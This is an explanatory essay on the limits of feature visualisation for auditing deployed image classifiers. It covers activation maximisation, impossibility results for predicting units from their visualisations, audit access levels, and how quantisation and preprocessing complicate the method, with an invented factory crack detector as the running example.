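# Feature visualisation on deployed deep networks: its limits, its costs and the tests it must pass

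## What feature visualisation is and how it was developed on benchmark networks

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network by making an input that one chosen part of the network responds to strongly. A computer starts from an image of random noise and alters it a little at a time to strengthen that response. The finished image might show stripes, fur or the front of a car, and a person infers from it what that part of the network responds to. The technique took its familiar form between 2009 and 2017, mostly on image classifiers built for research and trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. It is a separate and harder question whether the technique works as well on a network that reads hospital scans or helps to steer a car.

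### Units, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. An image enters as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour. A neuron in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and in most modern image networks replaces a negative result with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives the right answers. In a convolutional network, the kind used in most of the early work, the same small set of weights slides across the whole image and produces a map of activations called a channel. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses "unit" for either a single channel or a single neuron. For convenience, we can also count output scores as units, such as the number that the last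 layer assigns to "banana".

The gradient of an activation with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the activation would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, so the gradient has 150,528 slopes. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes them all in one backward pass. Training uses the slopes with respect to the weights, while feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the image.

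The problem to solve is then

x* = argmax f(x) − λR(x)

where x is the image, f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, R(x) is a penalty on images that are unnatural in some specified way, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the x at which the expression after it is largest. This is activation maximisation. A deep network offers no formula for x*, so the computer climbs towards it by repeating the step

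x ← x + η∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient and η is the size of the step. If there is a penalty, the step follows the slope of the whole expression, ∇f(x) − λ∇R(x).

A linear unit, the simplest kind, shows why the penalty matters. It computes f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Its gradient is w at every image, so each step adds more of the same pattern and the activation grows without limit. Subtracting the penalty λ‖x‖², which is λ times the sum of the squared pixel values, creates a maximum at x* = w/(2λ), where the gradient w − 2λx is zero. This image is a picture of the weights, and it leaves out only their overall scale and the constant b. In deeper units, the gradient changes from image to image and the activation has many peaks, so the optimisation may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

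### From noise to a finished image

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a full procedure for Inception-V1, a Google image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. One run targets unit 11 in a middle layer named mixed4a. The computer starts with an image of random values. It passes the image through the network, reads the unit's activation, computes the gradient and changes the image slightly to raise the activation. The standard settings repeat these steps 2,560 times, and structure gradually replaces the noise. Before each pass, the computer also pads the image's edges, shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding off.

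Without the disturbances and the other safeguards, the climb still raises the activation, often very high, but it produces high-frequency noise, in which brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. This is partly because f(x) does not reward images for looking like photographs, and far more possible images are noise than pictures. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point to the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert trace some of these to filters that skip pixels and pooling steps that condense each block of values into one, both of which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it travels backwards through the network. They add that nobody fully understands why the noise forms. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, in which a change too small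 for a person to notice alters a classifier's answer.

A regulariser steers the optimisation away from noisy images, and each kind has a drawback. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at every step, removes the noise but also discourages real edges. Random shifts and rotations work because a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect once the image moves. A generative prior, a separate model trained to produce realistic images, gives the most photographic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the prior. The 2017 method combines random shifts and rotations with a change of coordinates. It adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequency, scaled so that fine detail has no initial advantage, and treats colours in a similar way. The change of coordinates does not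 move the maxima, but it affects which of them the optimisation tends to reach. Newer methods change these components but keep the same optimisation loop.

The choice of f(x) also matters. A classifier usually converts its output scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the probability of "banana" can rise because every other score has fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore maximised the raw score, which produced clearer images than maximising the probability.

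### From small patches to Inception-V1

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation under that name. Their networks and images were small by later standards. The images were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12. They fixed the overall size of x by rescaling it after every step, rather than using a penalty. They ran gradient ascent from nine random starts per unit and found, to their surprise, that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each finished pattern back into the network and found that it mostly activated the intended unit. Some third-layer units produced shapes resembling digits, and others produced corners.

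The same report contains the first warning that the method might not scale to larger images. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same image. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple. They thought it might be unrealistic to expect one simple picture per unit as images grew, but hoped that convolutional networks would help.

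Results improved with convolutional networks. Simonyan and colleagues applied the method, with λ‖x‖² as the penalty, to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They obtained recognisable images for several classes, each mixing several aspects of the object. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added regularisers that made the images clearer and provided open-source tools for making them.

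Feature visualisation gained public attention in June 2015, when *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) showed images that a Google classifier associated with various objects. The post also started the optimisation from ordinary photographs, strengthening whatever a chosen layer already responded to, so that clouds turned into birds. The code came out soon afterwards as DeepDream and "grew into a small art movement" (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*). More usefully for checking a network, the dumbbells synthesised in *Inceptionism* had muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm, and concluded that visualisation can help to correct such training mishaps. The anecdote is persuasive, but the post reports no test of the network on dumbbells lying on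 the floor, which one would want to see before retraining it.

The 2017 article made the method widely known, with visualisations of every channel in Inception-V1 and a software library, Lucid, for producing more. A companion post, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), described how the features progress through the layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert claimed that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause, and they called feature visualisation one of the most promising directions in the field. They also wrote, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." Geirhos and colleagues have since questioned whether the images explain how a network processes natural photographs at all.

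"Feature Visualization" gives an example of how a single image can mislead. The first image optimised for a unit in layer mixed4a suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Optimising several images at once, with a reward for differing from one another, produced some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture was the better description. Real photographs broadly supported this description, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were similar enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

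### Saliency maps and dataset examples

Simonyan and colleagues presented feature visualisation and saliency maps in the same paper. Both use the gradient of the class score, but a saliency map shows which parts of an existing photograph most affect that score. To make one, they computed the gradient once at the photograph and marked each pixel by the size of its largest slope across the three colours. Bright areas are those where a small change would alter the score most. The method doesn't change the photograph to raise the score or generate a new image, and its result applies only to that photograph. Someone who wants to know why a system flagged a particular scan therefore needs a saliency map or a related method, because feature visualisation concerns what a unit responds to in general.

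Dataset examples are a more direct alternative to feature visualisation. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. The examples are real and varied, and can include images that activate the unit only moderately. But they can confound things that occur together. If every strongly activating photograph shows a dog on grass, the photographs alone are not enough to determine whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Erhan and colleagues had already complained that researchers must decide how many examples to keep and then guess what they have in common.

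Most careful work uses both synthetic images and dataset examples. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that the synthetic image establishes a causal link, while dataset examples test how the unit behaves in practice and whether anything else activates it. Their best-supported case is a family of units in Inception-V1 that respond to curves, for which visualisation was one of seven arguments. The others used real images, artificial curves drawn at controlled angles, rotated photographs, the weights leading into and out of the units, and a version of the detector with every weight set by hand. Few people auditing a network will have time for all seven, and even all seven did not let the researchers fully exclude a rare second stimulus that activates the units.

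### Units that respond to several things

Units often respond to more than one kind of stimulus. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in Inception-V1, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualisations show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property in common. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. A unit that responds to a dog's head from any angle also has several kinds of input, but they share one meaning. When feature visualisation is applied to a polysemantic unit, a single optimisation run may show only the cat and miss the car.

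The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues found a unit for cars in one layer of Inception-V1 whose signal was spread, in the next layer, over units that mainly responded to dogs. For example, two neurons that can take negative values define a plane, in which three features can be given directions 120 degrees apart. A feature present alone gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −½ along the other two, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative readings, so no information is lost. When two features are present together, each gives a reading of only ½. The arrangement therefore works best when the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs. A layer with many neurons has room for far more nearly independent directions than it has neurons.

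On this account the better target is often a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The right directions are hard to find, and a sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model trained to find them. It takes the activations a of one layer, computes a longer list h = ReLU(Wa + c), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and reconstructs a approximately as Dh. A standard form of training minimises ‖a − Dh‖² + α‖h‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of h to zero. If it works, one entry becomes active for cars and another for cats, and either can be used as f(x) in the usual optimisation.

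Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find directions learned by sparse autoencoders and similar methods clearer than single neurons. They ran three online experiments with 481 participants, using two ImageNet-era classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants recognised a common pattern more reliably for the learned directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This is good evidence that people can recognise the patterns, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them, and the autoencoder is itself a trained model that can be wrong. Learned directions may also not be better than neurons in every kind of network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that in language models ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders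 do.

### Benchmark networks, deployed networks and levels of evidence

Inception-V1 is a benchmark network, meaning a public research model trained on a standard dataset. Anyone can download its weights, search its training images and repeat a published run years later. A deployed network is one whose outputs people use in a service or product. It comes with its preprocessing (the cropping, scaling and colour conversion of inputs) and its runtime (the software and hardware that run it).

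Deployment can change much of what feature visualisation depends on. The training data may be private, so an outsider has no dataset examples to compare with the synthetic images. Engineers may have replaced the final layers, removed channels or joined the network to another model, so a catalogue of units made for the original no longer applies. An optimised runtime may store weights at lower precision, merge layers and omit the code for gradients, in which case the images have to be generated on a different copy of the network. Frequent updates to the weights also make existing images out of date. Errors are more serious too, because a wrong label in a diagnostic system may lead someone to leave a fault in place, whereas a wrong label for a unit in Inception-V1 spoils a figure in a paper.

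Evidence about feature visualisation comes at three levels. *Benchmark* evidence comes from public models on standard datasets. Evidence from a *research model for a real domain* comes from a network trained on, say, chest X-rays or road scenes, which nobody relies on for actual patients or traffic. Evidence from a *system in service* comes from the running version, with its own preprocessing and runtime, or from a copy shown to give matching outputs. The level depends on which network the researchers examined, regardless of how they intended to use the result. The experiments that made the method well known, from the digit networks of 2009 to Inception-V1, are all at the benchmark level.

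## Stating the claim that the images must support

A factory might use a neural network to flag cracked metal parts in photographs. An engineer visualises a unit in a late layer and gets an image full of thin, dark, branching lines. She might conclude that the unit responds to cracks, that it responds only to cracks, that the network does not use the batch number printed on each part, or that the system is safe to release. The image is fair evidence that the unit responds to something like a crack, but poor evidence that it responds to nothing else. It provides almost no evidence about whether the network uses batch numbers or whether the system is safe to release.

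*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that interpretability researchers state what they are explaining, under which assumptions and with what uncertainty. In the factory, that means writing down the claim, including the unit, network version and range of photographs it covers, before deciding what evidence would be enough.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

"This unit responds to cracks" is a causal claim, meaning that adding a crack to the picture raises the activation. The optimised image gives some evidence for this, because the computer changed the pixels and the activation rose, but it establishes only that this particular image drives the unit. "Crack" is the engineer's interpretation, and scratches, stray hairs or the edges of a casting might fit the picture equally well. To justify the word, she needs to measure the activation for pairs of photographs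 that differ only in the crack, and for some photographs of scratches and hairs. Dataset examples from the archive are a weaker test because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, they give only correlational explanations.

"It responds only to cracks" is a claim about every other possible input, so no number of convincing crack images can establish it. The search for exceptions also has to include moderate activations, which feature visualisation omits. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off one ResNet-50 channel at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each ImageNet validation image. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect. The channel's effect on each of them was about seven or eight times its effect on an average image,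 but they made up only 0.2 per cent of the set.

The less activating images can also show a different subject. One late-layer unit, neuron 136, responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Anyone who saw only the images that activated it most would probably have labelled it "snow". Neuron 140, in the same layer, responded to birds at all levels, though the type of bird varied with the level, so a simple label is sometimes about right.

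The claim that the network does not use the batch number is about the network's output. Finding no digits in the images is weak evidence for it, because the optimiser may have stopped at a different peak, or the number may act through units that nobody visualised. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar problem. Suppose every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. Its visualisation might still show a realistic cow on grass, and would then pass even their path-similarity check, which compares the intermediate units that visualisations and real photographs activate.

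The direct test is to blur or swap the batch numbers on real photographs, leave everything else unchanged and measure how much the crack score changes. If it changes by less than 0.01 on several thousand photographs from normal production, the engineer can claim exactly that, but not that the network never uses the batch numbers, because a new supplier's typeface might give a different result.

Whether the system is safe to release depends on the camera, the lighting, the threshold for raising a flag, what staff do when they see one, and the harm that a missed crack would cause. Showing that it is safe requires a measured rate of missed cracks on representative parts and a decision about what rate is acceptable. Unremarkable visualisations do not justify release, although one that seems to contain digits could be a reason to delay it until someone has tested the batch numbers.

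The choice of verb can easily turn a modest claim into a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) grades claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, on which evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung is association (A goes with B), the next is intervention (changing A changes B), and the highest is the counterfactual (for this same input, B would have been different if A had been).

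They applied the ladder to 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, and found that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had shown. That figure is rough, because a language model made the initial annotations, people checked those for 12 of the papers against the originals, and a more lenient reading of conventional phrases lowers the share from 53.5 to 47 per cent. The advice about wording is still useful. The engineer can directly check the claim that "unit 212 activates on thin dark lines", whereas "the network represents cracks in unit 212" implies that the unit does a particular job in the network's decision. Even if forcing the unit's activation up raises the crack score, the network may detect cracks just as well without that unit.

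### Exploratory and confirmatory use

Exploratory work generates hypotheses. As *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) explains, confirmatory work tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, often on new data, and deliberately restricts the researcher's freedom to change the analysis. The engineer is exploring when she looks through 500 visualisations and notices one that resembles digits. To test her suspicion, she could write down a prediction that swapping the batch number will move the crack score by more than 0.05 on at least 1% of parts, then take new photographs and run the test. If the visualisation was misleading, she has wasted an afternoon, but treating it as the test would have put a false claim about the network in her report.

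Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, similarly recommend using an interpretability method to supply the intuition behind a hypothesis and other methods to test it. They complain that researchers often fail to specify which results would support the hypothesis and which would count against it. This is a particular danger with images, because a viewer can usually find some resemblance afterwards.

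Choosing which image to show adds to the danger. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model of brain responses and obtained face-like images for the fusiform face area, a region already known to respond to faces. The clearest face did not come from the run with the highest activation, and the paper recommends inspecting several runs to choose representative images. This is sensible when the answer is known, but for an unfamiliar unit, the clearest image may be the one that best fits the viewer's guess. The paper also warns against using such extreme images to infer what a region "really encodes".

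Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploratory but not confirmatory use. They also advise outside auditors against relying on it to examine a network that someone else trained, because the owner could alter the network so that its visualisations show almost anything while its outputs on ordinary photographs barely change. Most owners have no such intention, but the case against confirmatory use is partly mathematical and doesn't depend on bad intent.

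### Predicting a unit from its minimum and maximum

If visualisations help someone to understand a unit, that person should be able to predict its activation on a new input. Geirhos and colleagues ask how accurate such a prediction is guaranteed to be. Let x be an input made of d numbers between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They model feature visualisation as

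Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

which lists the inputs where f is smallest and largest, and its values there. This is generous to the technique, since a real optimiser may stop at a lower peak. A decoder D is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of f at every input. It could be a formula, another network or a person looking at the images. Its error is

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞

which is the largest gap between the predicted and the true activation at any input.

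The baseline in Proposition 1 is a decoder that ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Its error is never more than (f_max − f_min)/2. For a unit that ranges from 0 to 1, it guesses 0.5 every time and is wrong by at most 0.5.

Theorem 1 shows that no decoder can guarantee anything better, even for some quite restricted classes of function. For every decoder D and every function f in the class, the class also contains a function f′ with the same visualisation, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

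‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2.

The theorem covers unrestricted functions, neural networks, neural networks trained to minimise expected loss, piecewise affine functions (made of straight pieces) and monotone functions (which never switch between rising and falling).

Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The result is still negative for all of these classes and for convex functions. Unless f is constant, some f′ in the class has the same visualisation, and the decoder places f′(x) on the wrong side of the midpoint for at least one input x.

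A small example shows why. Let x be the contrast of a crack, from 0 for no crack to 1 for a black one, and consider two units:

f₁(x) = 0.1x for x ≤ 0.5, and 0.05 + 1.9(x − 0.5) for x > 0.5

f₂(x) = 1.9x for x ≤ 0.5, and 0.95 + 0.1(x − 0.5) for x > 0.5

f₁ and f₂ both increase from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so both have Φ = (0, 1, 0, 1). The engineer sees the same two images for each unit, a clean part and a part with a black crack. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0.05 and f₂ is 0.95, so the first unit barely responds to a half-contrast crack, while the second responds almost fully.

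A decoder receives the same information in both cases, so it must make the same prediction g at x = 0.5. The errors |g − 0.05| and |g − 0.95| sum to at least 0.9, so one of them is at least 0.45. If the decoder only has to choose between "closer to the maximum" and "closer to the minimum", either choice is wrong for one of the units. Moving the two middle values closer to 0 and 1 brings the unavoidable error as close as we like to the 0.5 in the theorem.

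Knowing that f is a neural network doesn't help, because each of these functions is a very small one: f₁(x) = 0.1x + 1.8 ReLU(x − 0.5) and f₂(x) = 1.9x − 1.8 ReLU(x − 0.5). Knowing that someone trained f doesn't help either, because for any such f, Geirhos and colleagues construct training data in which an input x has the label 1 with probability f(x). The network that minimises the expected loss on those data is f.

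### Functions that the images do determine

The table summarises their results for the main classes of function.

| What the user knows about f | Guaranteed to predict f(x), exactly or closely? | Guaranteed to tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | Not in general | Only if L is small |
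| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotone | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph. Knowing that f is convex would rule out f₂ in the example, but the worst error could still be a quarter of the range or more.

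A limit on the slope helps if it is tight enough. In the crack example, f starts at 0 and must reach 1, so a slope of at most L confines f(0.5) to the interval from 1 − L/2 to L/2. A limit of 1.9 gives an interval of 0.05 to 0.95, which is just wide enough to allow both f₁ and f₂. A limit of 1.2 narrows the interval to 0.4 to 0.6, and a limit of 1 leaves only the straight line f(x) = x. A limit of 2 or more gives no information about f(0.5).

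This partial exception is hard to use on a deployed image classifier. Someone would have to show that L is small for the unit, and adversarial examples suggest that L is large in ordinary classifiers. Training against adversarial examples tends to lower L, but Geirhos and colleagues could still manipulate the visualisations of a ResNet-50 trained this way.

An affine function of one input, f(x) = ax + b, is a straight line, and two points determine it. With two inputs, the minimum and maximum may not determine the function. Suppose the minimum is 0 at (0, 1) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 0). Then f(x) = (1 − c)x₁ + c(1 − x₂) fits for every c between 0 and 1, and its value at (1, 1) is 1 − c, which could be anything in that range.

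Activation maximisation with the penalty λ‖x‖² recovers a linear unit's weights. Without the penalty, the optimiser pushes every pixel to 0 or 1, and the result shows only whether each weight is positive or negative. Geirhos and colleagues accept that regularisation could make affine functions predictable. However, units deep in a network are rarely affine, so this helps in few of the cases that an operator cares about.

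### Whether trained networks behave better

These are worst-case results, so "No" in the table means only that no decoder is guaranteed to predict a unit correctly from its visualisation. A decoder may still predict a particular unit perfectly, but it would fail on another function with the same visualisation, and the user cannot tell from the visualisation which of the two functions she has.

The error measure is also strict because it counts only the worst input. In the crack example, if all contrasts are equally common, the straight-line guess g(x) = x has an average error of 0.225 for either unit, compared with about 0.36 for the midpoint guess. Knowing that the activation rises with contrast therefore helps in practice, although it doesn't improve the guarantee.

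The strongest reply is that training on real photographs may seldom produce the awkward functions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn in ordinary training, but they leave open how often this happens. In earlier experiments that they discuss, people who saw a unit's visualisations did better than chance at picking which of two photographs activated it strongly. But the photographs came from the two extremes of the unit's range, which makes the task easier than predicting the response to an ordinary input.

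Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether units that behave more linearly are easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the gradient turned during optimisation and compared this with an existing score of how well people understood each unit. Units whose gradient turned less at the start had better scores (a rank correlation of −0.36), but the relationship weakened over the full run, and a second measure of linearity showed no relationship (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, and by their own distinction it is exploratory, because they compared many run lengths and the correlation stood out only at the start.

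The ResNet-50 results give some reason for doubt. Neuron 136, which responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs, came from ordinary training, and nobody designed it to mislead. Oikarinen and Weng used real photographs rather than synthetic images, but the difficulty is the same because the top of a unit's activation range can be a poor guide to the rest.

One response is to show people more than the maximum. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose sampling images from

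q(x) = p(x) exp(βf(x))/Z

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, β sets how strongly the sampling favours high activations, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The samples should look natural and cover a range of activations. If we knew p and q exactly, we could recover f, up to its scale and an added constant, from the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) wherever natural images occur. A person who looks at a few dozen samples knows far less than that, so the method may improve the guesses without providing a guarantee.

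How well people can predict a deployed network's responses from its visualisations must therefore be tested on that network. In the factory, the engineer could choose photographs that span a unit's whole range of activations, including faint cracks and scratches, and ask colleagues to predict the activations after seeing the visualisations. A second group could make the same predictions after seeing dataset examples instead. If the first group did no better, the visualisations would have been no more useful for prediction than examples already in the archive.

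## Getting the access that the method needs to a deployed network

The factory with the crack detector can serve as a running example. The added details below are all invented. A supplier took ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, replaced its 1,000 output scores with a single crack score and trained it further on photographs of metal parts. A camera on the production line saves each photograph as a JPEG file. A small computer beside the line decodes the file, crops the image around the part, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the colours. It then runs a compressed version of the network, which gives a crack score between 0 and 1. A hand-written rule rejects the part if the score exceeds 0.7 in two photographs. The supplier retrains the network every three months. The engineer can send photographs to the computer, which returns "pass" or "reject".

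To visualise unit 212, in a late layer, she needs access that the production line does not give her. She needs the weights to run the network herself. She also needs the activation of unit 212, which is the f(x) to maximise, and its gradient with respect to the input. Finally, she needs the exact preprocessing, because it determines what the numbers in x mean. If the network expects colours in the order red, green, blue and her copy assumes the reverse, rust will look blue in her images.

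### What auditors can learn at each level of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access. The first two columns of the table follow the paper's definitions, and the third applies them to feature visualisation.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Is feature visualisation possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Not for inner units, and rarely practical for output scores |
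| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations | Not by gradient ascent, though visible activations allow a search for dataset examples |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any computation on the network, without copying the weights | Yes |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, code, training data and deployment details | Not alone, but it can supply the preprocessing and real photographs for comparison |

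Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access cannot study a system's parts separately, such as a filter placed before or after the network. These auditors also have to guess which inputs are worth trying, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on them without fixing the underlying fault. As of January 2024, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading developers' systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. The paper is a review and an argument, so it doesn't measure how many more faults auditors find when they have the weights. Auditors can still easily follow its advice to disclose their level of access.

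*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries give evidence about how a particular system behaves. Stronger access carries more risk, and the paper leaves open when an audit needs it. Feature visualisation needs both kinds of access. The engineer can make the images only from a copy that provides gradients, and can check that the copy behaves like the deployed network only by querying that network.

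A supplier that wants to keep its weights secret can offer de facto white-box access. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards for this, including programming interfaces and secure research environments. The engineer could submit her code to the supplier's server and receive only the finished images. The images may still disclose something the supplier wanted to protect, because the optimised image of a linear unit is a picture of its weights. If the supplier chooses the units and makes the images, the engineer has to trust its choices, so she should select the units and random starting points herself.

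### Prediction-only interfaces, integers and compiled code

Published work documents some of the obstacles on the production line. Others are engineering inferences from how such systems work, and no published measurement of feature visualisation supports them.

A prediction-only interface provides no gradients, but the engineer could in principle estimate them. She would slightly raise one of the 150,528 numbers in an image, query the network, record the change in the score and repeat this for every other number. Each step of gradient ascent would take 150,529 queries, and the standard 2,560 steps would take about 385 million. At 100 queries a second, one image would take about 45 days. Methods that alter many pixels at once need fewer queries but give less accurate gradient estimates.

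Even this requires the numerical crack score, since a slight change to one pixel hardly ever turns "pass" into "reject". She would also learn nothing about unit 212. She could train a substitute network to imitate the answers, but the substitute would have its own inner units. She needs a copy of the network. Without one, she would do better to swap batch numbers on real photographs, which requires only queries.

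The compressed network stores its numbers as 8-bit integers, a practice called quantisation. It replaces a value v with

s × round(v/s)

where s is a fixed step. With s = 0.1, both 0.46 and 0.54 become 0.5. The result stays constant between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and gradient ascent has nothing to follow. Engineers who train quantised networks have a standard way round this. They keep the rounding when they compute activations, but treat it as having a slope of 1 when they compute gradients. The engineer could do the same for feature visualisation if the supplier gave her the rounded weights and the step sizes, although the gradients would be approximate. That this would produce useful images is engineering inference.

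Eight-bit quantisation also caps activations. With s = 0.1 and 256 levels starting at zero, the highest possible activation is 25.5. This may be enough for ordinary photographs, but feature visualisation looks for images that produce extreme activations. An image that drives unit 212 to 60 in an unquantised copy would reach only 25.5 on the production line, as would many less extreme images. The engineer should therefore run the finished image through the quantised version too.

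A compiled runtime, which translates the network into fast code for particular hardware, may be unable to compute gradients. The documentation for Keras, a library for building neural networks, describes its OpenVINO option as supporting "model inference only", so it can make predictions but cannot train. An engineer can solve this by rebuilding the network with the deployed weights in a framework that computes gradients, such as PyTorch, but then has to check the copy against the original.

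### Preprocessing, ensembles and rules

Gradients do not pass cleanly through JPEG decoding, which involves rounding. The simplest remedy is to start the optimisation after the preprocessing, with the 224 by 224 image that enters the network. However, the resulting image may be one that the preprocessing could never produce from a camera photograph. To check this, the engineer can convert it back into an ordinary picture, save it as a JPEG file, send it through the real preprocessing and measure how much of the activation remains. This is engineering inference, but it is well documented that seemingly minor preprocessing details affect a network's outputs.

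*SysNoise* (2023) is a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment systems. Its ResNet-50 classified 76.39 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly under its training conditions. A different JPEG decoder lowered accuracy by 0.98 percentage points, because software libraries decode the same file with slightly different arithmetic. A different resizing method lowered it by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst, and a different convention for the edges of a pooling layer lowered it by 1.24. Using eight-bit integers reduced accuracy by 0.06 points on its own, but by 1.09 when added to other changes. All the changes together lowered accuracy by 3.95 points, which made the ResNet-50 less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34 had been under its original conditions.

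The pixel differences from resizing and colour conversion often lay along the edges and corners of objects. This could matter for a crack detector, since a thin crack is little more than an edge. *RobustMQ* (2023), a benchmark for quantised networks, also tests the effect of differences between decoders and resizing methods, on the grounds that they are always present on small devices. However, *SysNoise* simulated deployment with benchmark networks and measured accuracy, so its results do not show how much a particular unit's visualisation would change.

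The supplier can remedy this by naming the exact libraries, versions and settings in use. It can also make the network less sensitive to them by choosing a resizing method at random during training. In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained this way averaged 76.16 per cent accuracy across six resizing methods, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. One trained with a single common method averaged 74.46 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.02 points.

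The network may also be only one part of the decision. If the production line averaged the scores of three networks (an ensemble), the average would have a gradient, so the engineer could visualise both the average and units in each network. If the networks voted, she would have to visualise the scores behind the votes, because a vote changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. The rule about two photographs is ordinary software, which she can read and test directly. A picture of unit 212 would not explain why the line passed a cracked part whose second photograph scored 0.69. Casper and colleagues document how hard it is to separate such components from outside, but the remedies given here are engineering inference.

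### Comparing the original checkpoint with the network in service

The supplier can often most easily provide the original checkpoint, the file of weights saved at the end of training, but this may compute a different function from the one in service. Let A be the checkpoint with its training preprocessing, and B everything that runs on the production line up to the crack score, including the decoder and the quantised weights. A and B may give different outputs for the same JPEG file. An image that maximises unit 212 in A need not maximise the corresponding unit in B, and that unit may not exist in B if the supplier removed channels to save time.

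To measure the gap, the engineer can collect several thousand original files from normal production, plus extra ones with scores near 0.7, where a small difference can change a decision. She runs every file through A and B, applies the same rule to both outputs and compares the decisions. She also compares the scores and the activations of unit 212 if the supplier can make the runtime output them. For the activations, she should record the largest difference as a share of the unit's range as well as the correlation, because the correlation would be perfect even if every activation in B were half the one in A.

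Comparing accuracy is no substitute for comparing individual answers. Suppose that networks A and B each misjudge 100 of 10,000 parts, so both are 99 per cent accurate. If they misjudge entirely different parts, they disagree on 200. Similarly, switching to 8-bit integers in *SysNoise* lowered accuracy by 0.06 points, but it could have changed a larger share of the answers, correcting some mistakes and introducing others.

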